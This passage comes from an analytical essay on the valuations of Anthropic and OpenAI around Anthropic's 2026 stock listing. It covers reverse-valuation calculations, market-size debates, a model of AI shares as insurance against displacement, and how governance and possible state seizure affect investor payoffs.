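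The prospectus supported two valuations. Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering. At the top of the original price range, that gave a basic value of $1.02 trillion, according to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* Including options and stock awards that might later become shares gave a fully diluted value of $1.4 trillion. At $83 a share, the two figures were about $1.1 trillion and $1.49 trillion. The fully diluted figure is somewhat too high because option holders must pay for their shares and some awards will lapse, while the basic figure leaves out shares that staff are very likely to receive.

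Post-money valuations use a fully diluted share count, so the $965 billion valuation from May should be compared with the fully diluted $1.49 trillion. About $105 billion of that was new money from the share sales. Without it, Anthropic was worth about $1.39 trillion, a little over 40 percent more than in May. Comparing the May figure with the basic $1.1 trillion would show a rise of only 14 percent, and almost none after removing the new money.

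Unlike Square, Anthropic listed above its last private price, and public investors paid the higher price for shares without a refund right. This is evidence that the May investors had not overpaid, but it isn't a clean test, because the company had grown in the almost six months since then. Its revenue for the third quarter alone was $17 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

*Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that over the summer investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion. The offer price valued the company about 25 percent below that. But by then the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had fallen 13 percent from its October peak, and the valuation OpenAI was seeking had dropped by about as much. A general loss of enthusiasm for AI would lower both labs' valuations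 without changing investors' views of which lab would win.

Banks and companies negotiate an offer price, often below what investors would pay. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, and trading opened at $111.50, which briefly took the company's fully diluted value to $2 trillion. The shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 24 November they had fallen as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). On 1 December they passed $110 again.

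Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by more than $600 billion from its low on 24 November to 1 December. Pejic attributes the recovery to news about the company's cryptography results and to its inclusion in an MSCI index. The cryptography news might have changed what people expected Anthropic to earn, but the index inclusion shouldn't have, because index funds must buy the stocks in their index whether or not they expect those companies to win. The public offering also covered only about 8.5 percent of the shares outstanding, so a small group of buyers and sellers was setting the price for the whole company.

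Scarcity may also raise the price. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Investors who believe AI will be hugely profitable but have no opinion about which lab will lead still have few ways to buy a frontier lab on the US stock market without also buying an advertising or rocket business. Many of them will buy Anthropic. Their purchases raise its price but don't reflect a view on how the labs will divide the profits. Some of these investors might move their money once OpenAI's shares are available.

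### What the listing did to OpenAI's prospects

OpenAI was raising money in the same weeks, on worsening terms. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and unnamed sources described the round as a bridge to an IPO, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). By early November it was seeking at most $20 billion and had secured about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). SoftBank, which had invested $30 billion in March, was discussing investing only a few hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

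When too few people want a listed share at its current price, the price falls. In a private round, a company can instead keep the price fixed and sell fewer shares, as OpenAI could at its $1.25 trillion valuation. The small amount raised is therefore a sign that OpenAI's market value was below $1.25 trillion, and that the true November ratio was below the 0.84 in the table.

Analysts argued in June that whichever lab listed first would have an advantage, because there might not be enough investor demand for two such large offerings (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, 2026). OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Pejic expects the market to value it far below $1.25 trillion, because it had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating losses were 24 times as large as Anthropic's.

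Anthropic's share price gives a rough check on this. At $83 a share, the company's fully diluted value was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The same multiple would make OpenAI worth about $880 billion, close to its price in March and well short of $1.25 trillion. At $110, which Anthropic's shares reached on 1 December, the multiple is 29 and OpenAI would be worth about $1.16 trillion. OpenAI's larger losses justify a lower multiple than Anthropic's, so Pejic may still be right, but the conclusion depends heavily on which week's share price one uses.

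Listing below the last private price could also harm a company directly. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 24 percent of unicorns had given recent investors a veto over such a listing, and about 15 percent had guaranteed them a minimum return if it went ahead. If OpenAI's newest investors have similar rights, a low price would force it either to give them extra shares at the expense of staff and earlier investors, or to wait. Waiting would leave it dependent on private investors who had just reduced their commitments. A low valuation in 2027 could then result partly from Anthropic having listed first, and only partly from investors expecting OpenAI to lose.

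## What revenue the valuations require, and whether they add up

A reverse valuation starts with a company's price and solves for the revenue that would justify it, instead of forecasting revenue to estimate a price. An analyst can do this for several AI labs, add up the required revenues, and compare the total with the size of the market. If the total is larger than any plausible market, either the prices or the analyst's assumptions must be wrong.

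### Peterson's calculation

Peterson ran this calculation in October 2026 on the two labs' spring valuations, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. He treats each headline price as the value of the lab's operations, ignoring the effect of special share terms. Revenue starts at the pace each lab reported at the time, $24 billion a year for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and grows by the same percentage every year for ten years. The margin is the share of revenue left as cash after running costs, taxes and investment. It starts at −10 percent and rises in a straight line to 25 percent in year ten. Investors discount future cash at 15 percent a year. After year ten, the cash grows by 2 percent a year forever. The equation, in its basic form, is

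P = Σ R(t) m(t) / (1 + r)^t + R(10) m(10) (1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)^10]

where P is the price, R(t) is revenue in year t, m(t) is the margin in that year, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate after year ten. The sum runs over the first ten years, and the last term is the value of everything afterwards. The only unknown is R(10), because the starting revenue and R(10) together fix the revenue in every year between.

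To justify their valuations, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion in annual revenue and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. Reaching those figures would take a decade of revenue growth at 49 percent a year for OpenAI and 41 percent for Anthropic.

Most of the value comes from cash flow after those ten years. OpenAI would generate about $330 billion of free cash flow in year ten. If that grew by 2 percent a year from then on, the later cash flows would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten at a 15 percent discount rate. Discounting over ten years divides this by about 4, which leaves $640 billion today, or 75 percent of OpenAI's price. For Anthropic the share is 74 percent. Investors who pay these prices are relying mainly on what the labs will earn after 2036, when the industry may look very different.

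Peterson's more optimistic case assumes a 10 percent discount rate and a margin that reaches 40 percent. OpenAI would then need only $347 billion of revenue in year ten, and Anthropic $386 billion.

### Why the two answers are so far apart

The difference comes mostly from the last term of the equation, the value of cash received after year ten. At a 15 percent discount rate, each dollar of cash in year ten adds $1.94 to the price through the growing stream that follows it. At 10 percent, it adds $4.92. After multiplying by the margins, each dollar of year-ten revenue supports about 48 cents of the price in the first case and $1.97 in the second, about four times as much.

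The discount rate matters more than the margin. Lowering the rate to 10 percent while keeping the 25 percent margin cuts OpenAI's required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $571 billion. Raising the margin to 40 percent while keeping the 15 percent rate cuts it only to $797 billion. The rate has a large effect because it discounts both the value of year ten to today and the value of every later year to year ten.

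In Peterson's other tests, halving the value assigned to the years after year ten raises the required revenue by about 63 percent, because the labs must then earn much more in the first ten years. Early losses matter less. OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, whereas Peterson's main case has it roughly breaking even over its first five years. Including those losses raises OpenAI's requirement to $1.63 trillion. Doubling both labs' starting revenue lowers the requirement by only 2 or 3 percent, so a strong quarter at Anthropic brings the company closer to its target but hardly changes the target itself.

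Comparable companies and Anthropic's own finances offer some evidence on which margin is more realistic. Peterson compares the labs with ServiceNow, a subscription software company that kept 34.5 percent of its 2025 revenue as cash, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which kept 15.6 percent. A 25 percent margin lies between them, and a 40 percent margin is above both. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing fell from more than 250 percent of quarterly revenue to 48 percent. Anthropic also said it made an operating profit in its latest quarter. But it has committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over about a decade, according to press reports that Peterson cites, and must pay about 80 percent of it regardless of demand. Those payments would lower the margin if customers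 spent less than expected.

Damodaran uses a 10 percent discount rate for Anthropic, which he considers riskier than average. He estimated that investors required a return of about 8 percent from the average US company in November 2025. A rate of 15 percent is high by that standard, but competition is one reason investors might demand it, since it raises the required return in Garlappi's model of patent races.

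Other analysts have done the same calculation with their own assumptions. In his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran worked backwards from $2 trillion, the rumoured price for Anthropic's stock market listing. With a 30 percent margin and a 10 percent rate, Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the market matured in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen. At the same price, Peterson's main case requires $3.1 trillion and his optimistic case $820 billion. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports a calculation by the research firm New Constructs that Anthropic would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 to justify $2 trillion. The firm suggested that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion.

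In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance professor Ludovic Phalippou (2026) objects to such calculations in general. He thinks valuation models work well when a buyer has a business plan and a fixed date for selling, but for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. The spread of results supports him. Reverse valuation is still useful for making investors' assumptions explicit enough to check against one another.

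### Comparing the total with the market

Peterson adds the two labs' revenue requirements together and compares the sum with a hypothetical $5 trillion in worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI completes for customers. At the spring prices, the labs would need $2.79 trillion, or 56 percent of that total, in the main case and $733 billion, or 15 percent, in the optimistic one. He also tested prices that investors and the press were discussing in the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those prices, the labs would need $5.37 trillion in the main case, more than the whole market, and $1.41 trillion in the optimistic one.

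The table shows these results next to two mixed cases and the prices of November 2026, when OpenAI was seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation and Anthropic listed at a fully diluted $1.49 trillion. The November column and the mixed cases in the last column come from applying Peterson's equation to those prices.

| Discount rate and year-ten margin | Spring prices ($1.82 trillion in total) | November prices ($2.74 trillion) | Prices discussed in autumn ($3.43 trillion) |
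|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 25% | $2.79 trillion (56% of market) | $4.27 trillion (85%) | $5.37 trillion (107%) |
| 15%, 40% | $1.68 trillion (34%) | $2.58 trillion (52%) | $3.25 trillion (65%) |
| 10%, 25% | $1.21 trillion (24%) | $1.84 trillion (37%) | $2.32 trillion (46%) |
| 10%, 40% | $0.73 trillion (15%) | $1.12 trillion (22%) | $1.41 trillion (28%) |

Only one of the twelve combinations exceeds the market, and lowering the discount rate to 10 percent would bring it below half the market. The $2 trillion price for Anthropic was a rumour when Peterson wrote, but its shares have since briefly reached that level. With Anthropic at that price and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, the main case would require about $5 trillion, roughly the whole market.

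A required share below 100 percent can still be hard to reach, because software companies, consultants and cloud sellers take part of what customers spend. Peterson writes the labs' required share as the fraction of customer spending that reaches any model developer, multiplied by the fraction of those receipts that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If 60 percent of spending reached model developers, a 56 percent share would require the two labs to take 93 percent of those receipts, leaving 7 percent for Google, xAI and all the open-weight developers.

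Chip makers need a large part of the same money. In an earlier set of slides, Damodaran estimated that Nvidia's market capitalization of nearly $3 trillion required an AI chip market of about $1 trillion a year. That was between a third and a half of the highest estimates of the whole AI market at the time. If chips took a third of customer spending and a lab kept 40 percent as cash, only 27 percent would be left for electricity, buildings, staff, taxes and everyone else. Adding Nvidia's required revenue to the labs' would count some money more than once, because a customer's dollar can pass from a lab to a cloud company to Nvidia and be revenue for all three.

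The $5 trillion figure is an assumption, and other estimates are very different. Anthropic has told investors that its potential market is $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's output, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). Fortune explains that such a figure is what a company could earn if it captured every possible sale, not a forecast. The two labs' combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. Reaching $5.37 trillion in ten years would take growth of 48 percent a year. The labs have recently grown far faster, but Epoch AI considers it natural to expect growth to slow as they approach the size of today's largest companies.

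Another estimate starts from spending on data centres rather than share prices. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several independent calculations and finds that the companies building AI infrastructure need between $2.4 trillion and $3 trillion a year of additional AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what they earn from AI now. Some of this would come from labs renting computing power, so it overlaps with the revenue the labs themselves need. A $5 trillion market by 2036 would be quite plausible if the infrastructure companies earn this revenue from real customers, but if they don't, the labs' valuations would be too high as well.

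### The big market delusion

*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) describes earlier overpricing of this kind in 1990s online retail, online advertising and cannabis. In its account, a large new market attracts founders and financiers who are each overconfident about winning it. Each company's price reflects its own backers' hopes, but together the prices imply more revenue than the market can provide, and a correction follows.

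The overconfidence comes partly from who takes part. In *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes*, Damodaran points out that big markets attract entrepreneurs and venture capitalists, who are among the most overconfident people. He also found that investors in these episodes played down competition and forgot that present and future rivals would share the growth.

Damodaran applied the idea to AI labs in slides from about November 2025, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*. He asked whether the revenue that would justify a price was possible, then plausible, then probable. A single lab might pass the first two tests. But investors were pricing the labs and the large technology companies' AI models at $1.5 trillion or more in total, while their combined revenue was less than $100 billion. He thought it entirely plausible that one or two would win, but he believed the market as a whole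 was overreaching.

Damodaran returned to the subject in June 2026, a week after SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on the stock market. In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, he valued SpaceX at $1.3 trillion, when investors were paying about $2.7 trillion. SpaceX's prospectus put the AI market at $26 trillion. Damodaran was willing to accept $5 trillion or $6 trillion, but expected low margins because data centres and electricity don't get much cheaper as a lab grows. In the August slides he called an earlier $22 trillion estimate, which bankers had produced for xAI, "more hallucination than estimate".

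SpaceX also shows how hard it is to tell which outcome a price depends on. The company plans to win a large part of the AI market with xAI's model, Grok, while renting data centres to Google and Anthropic. Damodaran compares this with a manufacturer that expects to dominate its industry but rents two thirds of its factory to its two biggest competitors. If Grok fails, SpaceX could still earn money from the labs that beat it, so its high price is not simply a bet on xAI winning.

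Damodaran's figures for the whole industry in August were less alarming than his diagnosis suggests. He put the combined price of AI product and service companies at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably conservative. To justify that price with a 20 percent margin, they would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if the market took fifteen years to mature. The ten-year figure is at the low end of the range he had accepted for the market's size in June. On his assumptions, prices were at the limit of what the market could support but not clearly beyond it. The combined price may also count some value twice, since Google's shares include its stake in Anthropic.

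By October he was more optimistic about Anthropic. He valued it at $1.48 trillion, with revenue approaching $1 trillion in 2036 and a range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). That revenue, for Anthropic alone, is about equal to the total he had called an overreach eleven months earlier. In between, Anthropic's revenue had grown from $7 billion in a year to $17 billion in a quarter. Anyone who concluded in November 2025 that the labs were jointly overpriced was relying on an estimate of the market that soon looked too low.

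Damodaran's valuation almost exactly matches Anthropic's listing price, yet the $1 trillion of revenue it assumes would be 17 to 20 percent of a $5 trillion to $6 trillion market. Investors could therefore have paid that price while expecting Anthropic to share the market with several strong competitors.

### When several high prices are consistent

A price reflects an average over all possible futures, so a lab with a small chance of a very large success can have a high valuation without being mispriced. Showing that the market is too small for every lab to succeed is therefore not enough to establish the big market delusion.

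Suppose the market will be worth $5 trillion in 2036, and one of four equally strong labs will take all of it. Each lab has a 25 percent chance of winning, so its expected revenue is $1.25 trillion. An analyst who correctly worked backward from each lab's price would find that it requires $1.25 trillion in revenue, for a total of $5 trillion, the size of the market. But one lab would earn $5 trillion and the rest nothing. The analyst would get the same figures if investors expected the four labs to split the market equally.

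The general rule is that expected revenues must add up to no more than the expected market. If S is the size of the market and s(i) is lab i's share of it, then

Σ E[s(i) S] = E[S Σ s(i)] ≤ E[S]

because the shares can't add up to more than one in any future. The rule holds however unequal the shares are. As in the earlier example with two labs, a total below the market therefore tells an observer nothing about whether investors expect one winner or several.

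Now suppose that each of the four labs attracts investors who give it a 50 percent chance of winning. Each lab's required revenue is then $2.5 trillion, and the total is $10 trillion, twice the market. Any one group of investors might be right, but all four can't be, because the chances add up to 200 percent. Someone who bought all four labs would be paying for twice as much revenue as the market could provide.

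The same excess could arise without anyone expecting a single winner. If each lab's investors were certain that it would get half of a shared market, each lab would again need $2.5 trillion and the total would again be $10 trillion. A total larger than the market means that investors' expectations are incompatible, but they could disagree either about who will win everything or about who will get the largest share. An accurate forecast of one winner would produce no excess, so the excess is evidence of mispricing and not a forecast of concentration.

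Before concluding that prices are too high, an analyst has to rule out errors in the calculation, such as misreading the discount rate. Investors in young companies often forecast what will happen if the company succeeds, then use a high rate to allow for the chance that it fails. Discounting at 15 percent gives the same price as discounting at 10 percent and assuming a chance of a little over 4 percent each year that the lab's revenue disappears for good. If the 15 percent rate includes that risk, the $5.37 trillion is the two labs' combined revenue if both survive. Each has a 64 percent chance of surviving ten years, so the same prices imply expected revenue of about $3.4 trillion, or 69 percent of the $5 trillion market, rather than more than the whole market.

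The size of the market is also uncertain, and the rule applies to its average rather than its most likely value. If there were a 90 percent chance of a $3 trillion market and a 10 percent chance of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic describes, the average would be $5.7 trillion. Valuations that together required $5 trillion in revenue would then be reasonable, even though the market would probably be much smaller and most investors would lose money.

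Labs may also earn money from sources outside Peterson's market, such as advertising, drug royalties or stakes in other businesses. This could explain a small excess but probably not a large one. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached annual revenue of just over $100 million. In Peterson's main case, each lab would need to produce more than thirty times as much cash a year as Accenture, one of the largest services companies, which produces about $11 billion.

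The delusion, in which investors are overconfident about one lab, can't fully explain why some large funds backed both OpenAI and Anthropic at these valuations. Those funds may expect a market larger than $5 trillion or require a return below 15 percent. Damodaran said in June that he would not bet on the whole sector himself. He expected its total valuation to fall, though a few companies would prove worth what investors had paid for them.

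## Hedging demand and gains that shareholders cannot claim

A reverse valuation treats a share price as payment for expected profits. But some people may also buy AI shares as insurance. For example, a worker who fears losing income to AI might want an asset that pays well if that happens. This demand would push prices above the value of expected profits. Conversely, investors might pay little for a lab they were sure would win if they expected a government to tax or seize it, or its directors to put other goals ahead of profit.

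### AI shares as insurance

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, studies the insurance motive in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). The model economy has two groups. A "household" represents the ordinary investors who set the prices of listed shares. "AI owners" hold founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies and other private claims that the household cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, a sudden jump in what AI can produce.

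In Chen's main case, a singularity raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it. A household that had consumed 70 of every 100 units would then consume 52.5 of 150, a quarter less than before, while the AI owners' consumption would rise from 30 to 97.5.

Listed AI companies do well in the same event. Their dividends rise from 15 percent of all dividends to 32 percent of a larger total, which multiplies them by 3.2. Other companies' dividends grow by only a fifth. How much this matters to the household depends on its stochastic discount factor,

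M = β (c′ / c)^(−γ)

where c is its consumption this year and c′ its consumption next year. Chen sets β, the preference for earlier money, at 0.96 and γ, the aversion to risk, at 4. When consumption falls to 0.75 of its old level, the bracket raised to the power −4 is about 3.2. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much as it would have been if consumption had stayed level.

With a 1 percent chance of a singularity each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares for about half that, 13.3 times. With a 0.5 percent chance, the multiples are 15.5 and 11.1, and with a 0.1 percent chance they are nearly equal.

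Part of that gap comes from AI dividends growing faster on average, rather than from insurance. In the model, if a dollar were worth the same to the household after a singularity as in any other year, AI shares would sell for about 11.8 times dividends and other shares for about 9.7. The insurance motive therefore more than doubles the price of AI shares. It also raises the price of other shares by over a third, because their dividends grow a little in a singularity too.

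The premium depends on the household being unable to buy the private stakes. If it could buy them, it would keep its share of consumption after a singularity and become richer instead of poorer. AI shares would then trade at about 9.1 times dividends and other shares at 8.8.

The possibility of extinction shrinks the premium, because nobody would collect dividends afterwards. If a fifth of singularities ended in extinction, the ratio at a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity would fall from 2.0 to 1.7.

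### Displacement before AI

Chen takes the mechanism from a 2012 paper by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas. In their model, new companies keep arriving with new products and take income from existing workers and firms. Investors want to protect themselves by owning the newcomers, but many of those companies don't exist yet. Investors instead buy growth shares, which are shares of companies with good prospects relative to their current profits, and accept lower average returns on them. Chen replaces the model's gradual displacement with a rare and severe event.

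Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman argue in *Winners and Losers* that people who own shares in innovative companies still miss some of the gains, because part goes to the innovators, who cannot sell claims on ideas they have yet to have. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's investors had no claim on what they built there. In the model, this unequal division can make investors demand a high return from the stock market as a whole, which lowers its price for the same profits. Displacement can therefore lower the price of the market while raising the price of the few shares that protect against it.

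### How far to trust the result

AI agents wrote almost all of Chen's paper. He supplied an outline of about a page and a half and a set of 25 tests. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude then drafted, checked and redrafted the paper, and he corrected a handful of errors by hand. In a preface he wrote himself, he reports a mistake in the third proposition. According to that proposition, a household sufficiently averse to risk would block AI development even when the total gains exceeded the losses, because it could not insure itself. The proposition is correct only without extinction, which Chen's outline should have left out of that part of the model. The agents meant to find such flaws missed this one. The pricing result doesn't rely on the proposition, and solving the pricing equation separately gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

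The bigger uncertainty is in the assumptions. If the household lost a tenth of its consumption in a singularity instead of a quarter, a 1 percent yearly chance would give a ratio of about 1.4, the same as a 0.5 percent chance of the larger loss. A 40 percent premium could therefore reflect either a mild displacement that is more likely or a severe one that is less likely. The model breaks down in Chen's more extreme example, where a singularity multiplies output by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was. The household's consumption then halves, and no finite price for AI shares satisfies the equation.

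The valuations in Chen's results also look too low. American shares have sold for more than 50 times dividends for most of the past decade, far above anything he finds, so only the ratios between his valuations are worth comparing with the real market. Chen offers one such comparison: the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. He concedes that this comparison is loose, because faster earnings growth explains part of the difference and the S&P 500 is itself full of AI companies.

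The hedging argument may be weakest in its assumption about who the investors are. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of household-held shares, and many of them would probably gain from an AI boom. A dollar would be worth less to them after a singularity, so they would want a discount on AI shares rather than pay a premium. Chen's result requires buyers who fear displacement and have enough money to move prices. Some well-paid professionals fit that description, but nobody has measured how much of the demand for AI shares comes from them.

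### Insurance and the number of winners

Chen treats all listed AI companies as one asset, so the premium depends on how the gains divide between the household and the AI owners, not on how they divide among the labs. In the example of labs A and B, each lab's value rises from $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion if displacement comes only with the $4 trillion prize and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in that case. The rise is the same whether one lab takes everything or the two share the prize, so the premium gives no evidence about concentration.

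If displacement comes instead with a sole winner, whatever the size of the prize, the insurance motive can have no effect on the share price. Suppose there is an even chance of a sole winner, and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much if that happens as if it doesn't. Each lab is still worth $1.5 trillion, because its average payoff is the same with one winner as with two. But the price of an option to buy A for $2 trillion rises from $0.25 trillion to $0.3 trillion, and an analyst who ignored the insurance motive would infer a 60 percent chance of a single winner.

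If Chen is right about the cause of the premium, Anthropic's listing should reduce it, since ordinary investors can now buy shares in a company that was private when he wrote in July 2026. The effect may be small because the offering covered less than a tenth of the shares, OpenAI is still private, and investors cannot buy stakes in labs that have not yet been founded.

### Who controls Anthropic

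A share in the winning lab works as insurance only if the lab's profits reach its shareholders. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

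Two special kinds of share give their holders control of Anthropic but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, holds one kind, which lets it elect a majority of the directors. The founders' company holds the other, a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that Anthropic expects the trust and the founders to elect all the directors between them, and that it warns investors that the trust may act against their economic interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

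Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't vote out directors who delayed a profitable model or turned down a profitable customer, and they couldn't force a sale. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. He says Twitter's directors had a duty to accept an offer far above what their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they considered Musk the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that duty, so its shareholders might miss out on such a high price.

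The founders do own ordinary shares, which gives them a reason to want profits. They have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so the reason is weaker than it would be for most founders.

It is hard to say how much all this lowers the price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's legal status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Porcaro reports that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade only slightly below its voting ones, which suggests that investors don't usually pay much for votes. But the people who control Alphabet want its profits as much as the non-voting shareholders do. Anthropic's trustees have a different aim, which would probably conflict most with profit if the company won outright, because a lab without rivals would affect nearly everyone. Any governance discount would therefore apply mainly to the winner-take-all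 outcome. Investors ordered far more shares than were on offer, so few can have thought the problem serious at $83 a share.

A catastrophe could also wipe out the winner's profits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The company would be the first to bear any losses that insurers did not pay.

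### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI once limited its investors' gains by contract. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI told investors that its mission came before profit and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also warned that it might be hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work.

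A cap matters only to investors who think the lab might earn more than the cap allows. If lab A's investors could never receive more than $2 trillion, A would still be worth $1.5 trillion in the shared case, where it never earns more than the cap. In the winner-take-all case it would be worth $1 trillion, because the cap limits what investors receive if A is the sole winner.

Sam Altman gave a similar reason for dropping the caps, telling staff in May 2025 that they had made sense when one dominant effort to build general AI seemed likely, but not in a world with many strong companies. OpenAI replaced them with ordinary shares that October. The nonprofit kept control, and according to Porcaro, it holds a 26 percent stake and can appoint the whole board. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would dilute other investors only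 after an enormous success. Chief executives of AI labs rarely say they expect several winners, as Altman did here, though he was also trying to make the company easier to invest in.

### What a state might take

Governments could take a dominant company's profits in several ways, and shareholders would lose different amounts under each. An ordinary profits tax would fall on a sole winner and on two competitors alike, so it would lower share prices in both cases without affecting the comparison between them. Only measures aimed at a dominant lab would affect that comparison.

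A break-up may cost shareholders less than it sounds, because they would keep their stake in the business and lose mainly the extra profit that comes from having no competitors. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received shares in the 34 successor companies. Suppose competition cuts the labs' combined profits by a third, as in the earlier variation on the example. If investors expected the state to break up any winner, each lab would be worth $1 trillion beforehand, the same as if investors expected a shared market.

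Shareholders could lose far more if the government seized a lab. The US Constitution requires just compensation for private property, and buying all of Anthropic at its market price would cost well over a trillion dollars. Porcaro argues that the government might instead seize only the trust's and the founders' special shares, which control the company but have no claim on its profits. A court would probably price those shares above zero but far below the value of the whole company. The other shareholders would keep their shares in a lab that the government ran, and their claim for compensation might be weak because the charter allowed directors to put other goals ahead of profit. Porcaro doesn't expect this soon, and courts have little precedent for it.

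Redistribution would reduce the demand for AI shares as insurance. Chen considers a tax on the AI owners that pays the household after a singularity. With a 30 percent tax, 15 percent of which is lost to waste, his formula turns the household's 25 percent loss into a gain of about 10 percent. The household then has little need for insurance, and the ratio between AI shares and others falls from 2.0 to about 1.1 at a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity. A real tax would probably also reduce the listed companies' dividends, which Chen's tax leaves unchanged.

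### The two labs again

Suppose the state takes half of the prize if a single lab wins it, and nothing if the labs share it. Half is an arbitrary figure, but it shows the size of the problem. Each lab is worth $0.75 trillion if investors are certain of one winner and still $1.5 trillion if they are certain of a shared market. If w is again the probability they give to a single winner, each lab is worth 1.5 − 0.75w trillion dollars. A modest valuation is therefore compatible with a strong expectation of one winner. A price of $1.125 trillion, for example, could mean that w is 50 percent, or that investors are certain of a shared market and expect a prize a quarter smaller.

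The measures that did distinguish the two cases suffer as well.

| Expected market (money in $ trillion) | Value of A | Option to buy A at 2 | Debt of 0.5 owed by A | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab takes all and keeps it | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.82 |
| One lab takes all, state takes half | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.82 |
| Even chance of one winner or equal halves, winner keeps all | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
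| Even chance of one winner or equal halves, state takes half from a sole winner | 1.125 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.03 |
| Equal halves | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |

The option becomes worthless because the winner's shareholders never receive more than $2 trillion. An option with a lower exercise price would still be worth something, but an analyst would have to know how much the state would take to interpret its price.

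The correlation also fails in a less obvious way, because the labs' final payoffs can be positively correlated even when investors think a sole winner is nearly as likely as not. When investors were unsure which case they were in and the winner kept everything, the correlation turned negative once w, the probability of a sole winner, passed 10 percent. If the state takes half, it turns negative only above about 48 percent. A sole winner then lowers the two labs' combined value, so uncertainty about which case will occur moves both labs in the same direction and hides the rivalry between them.

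The debt keeps its price because the winner can still repay it after losing half. Lenders care whether A survives, not how much its shareholders collect, so debt is the more reliable measure here. That would no longer be true if the state took nearly everything before lenders were paid.

The two distortions needn't cancel, even though one raises prices and the other lowers them. Suppose again that there is an even chance of a sole winner, that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in that event, and that the state takes half of the winner's prize. Each lab is worth $1.05 trillion, less than the $1.125 trillion it would be worth if investors did not fear displacement. The shares now pay least when investors need the money most, so people who fear displacement would want to hold fewer of them.

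## How rival companies' shares move when a new model is released

Fears of losing a job to AI, or of a government seizing a lab, probably change little from week to week, so they distort the change in a share price around a model's release less than they distort the price itself. Rival companies' shares are the most useful to watch because their reaction may show whether investors think the labs are competing for a fixed amount of profit. Bond and credit prices may also react to releases, but they reflect different risks.

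### Business stealing and market expansion

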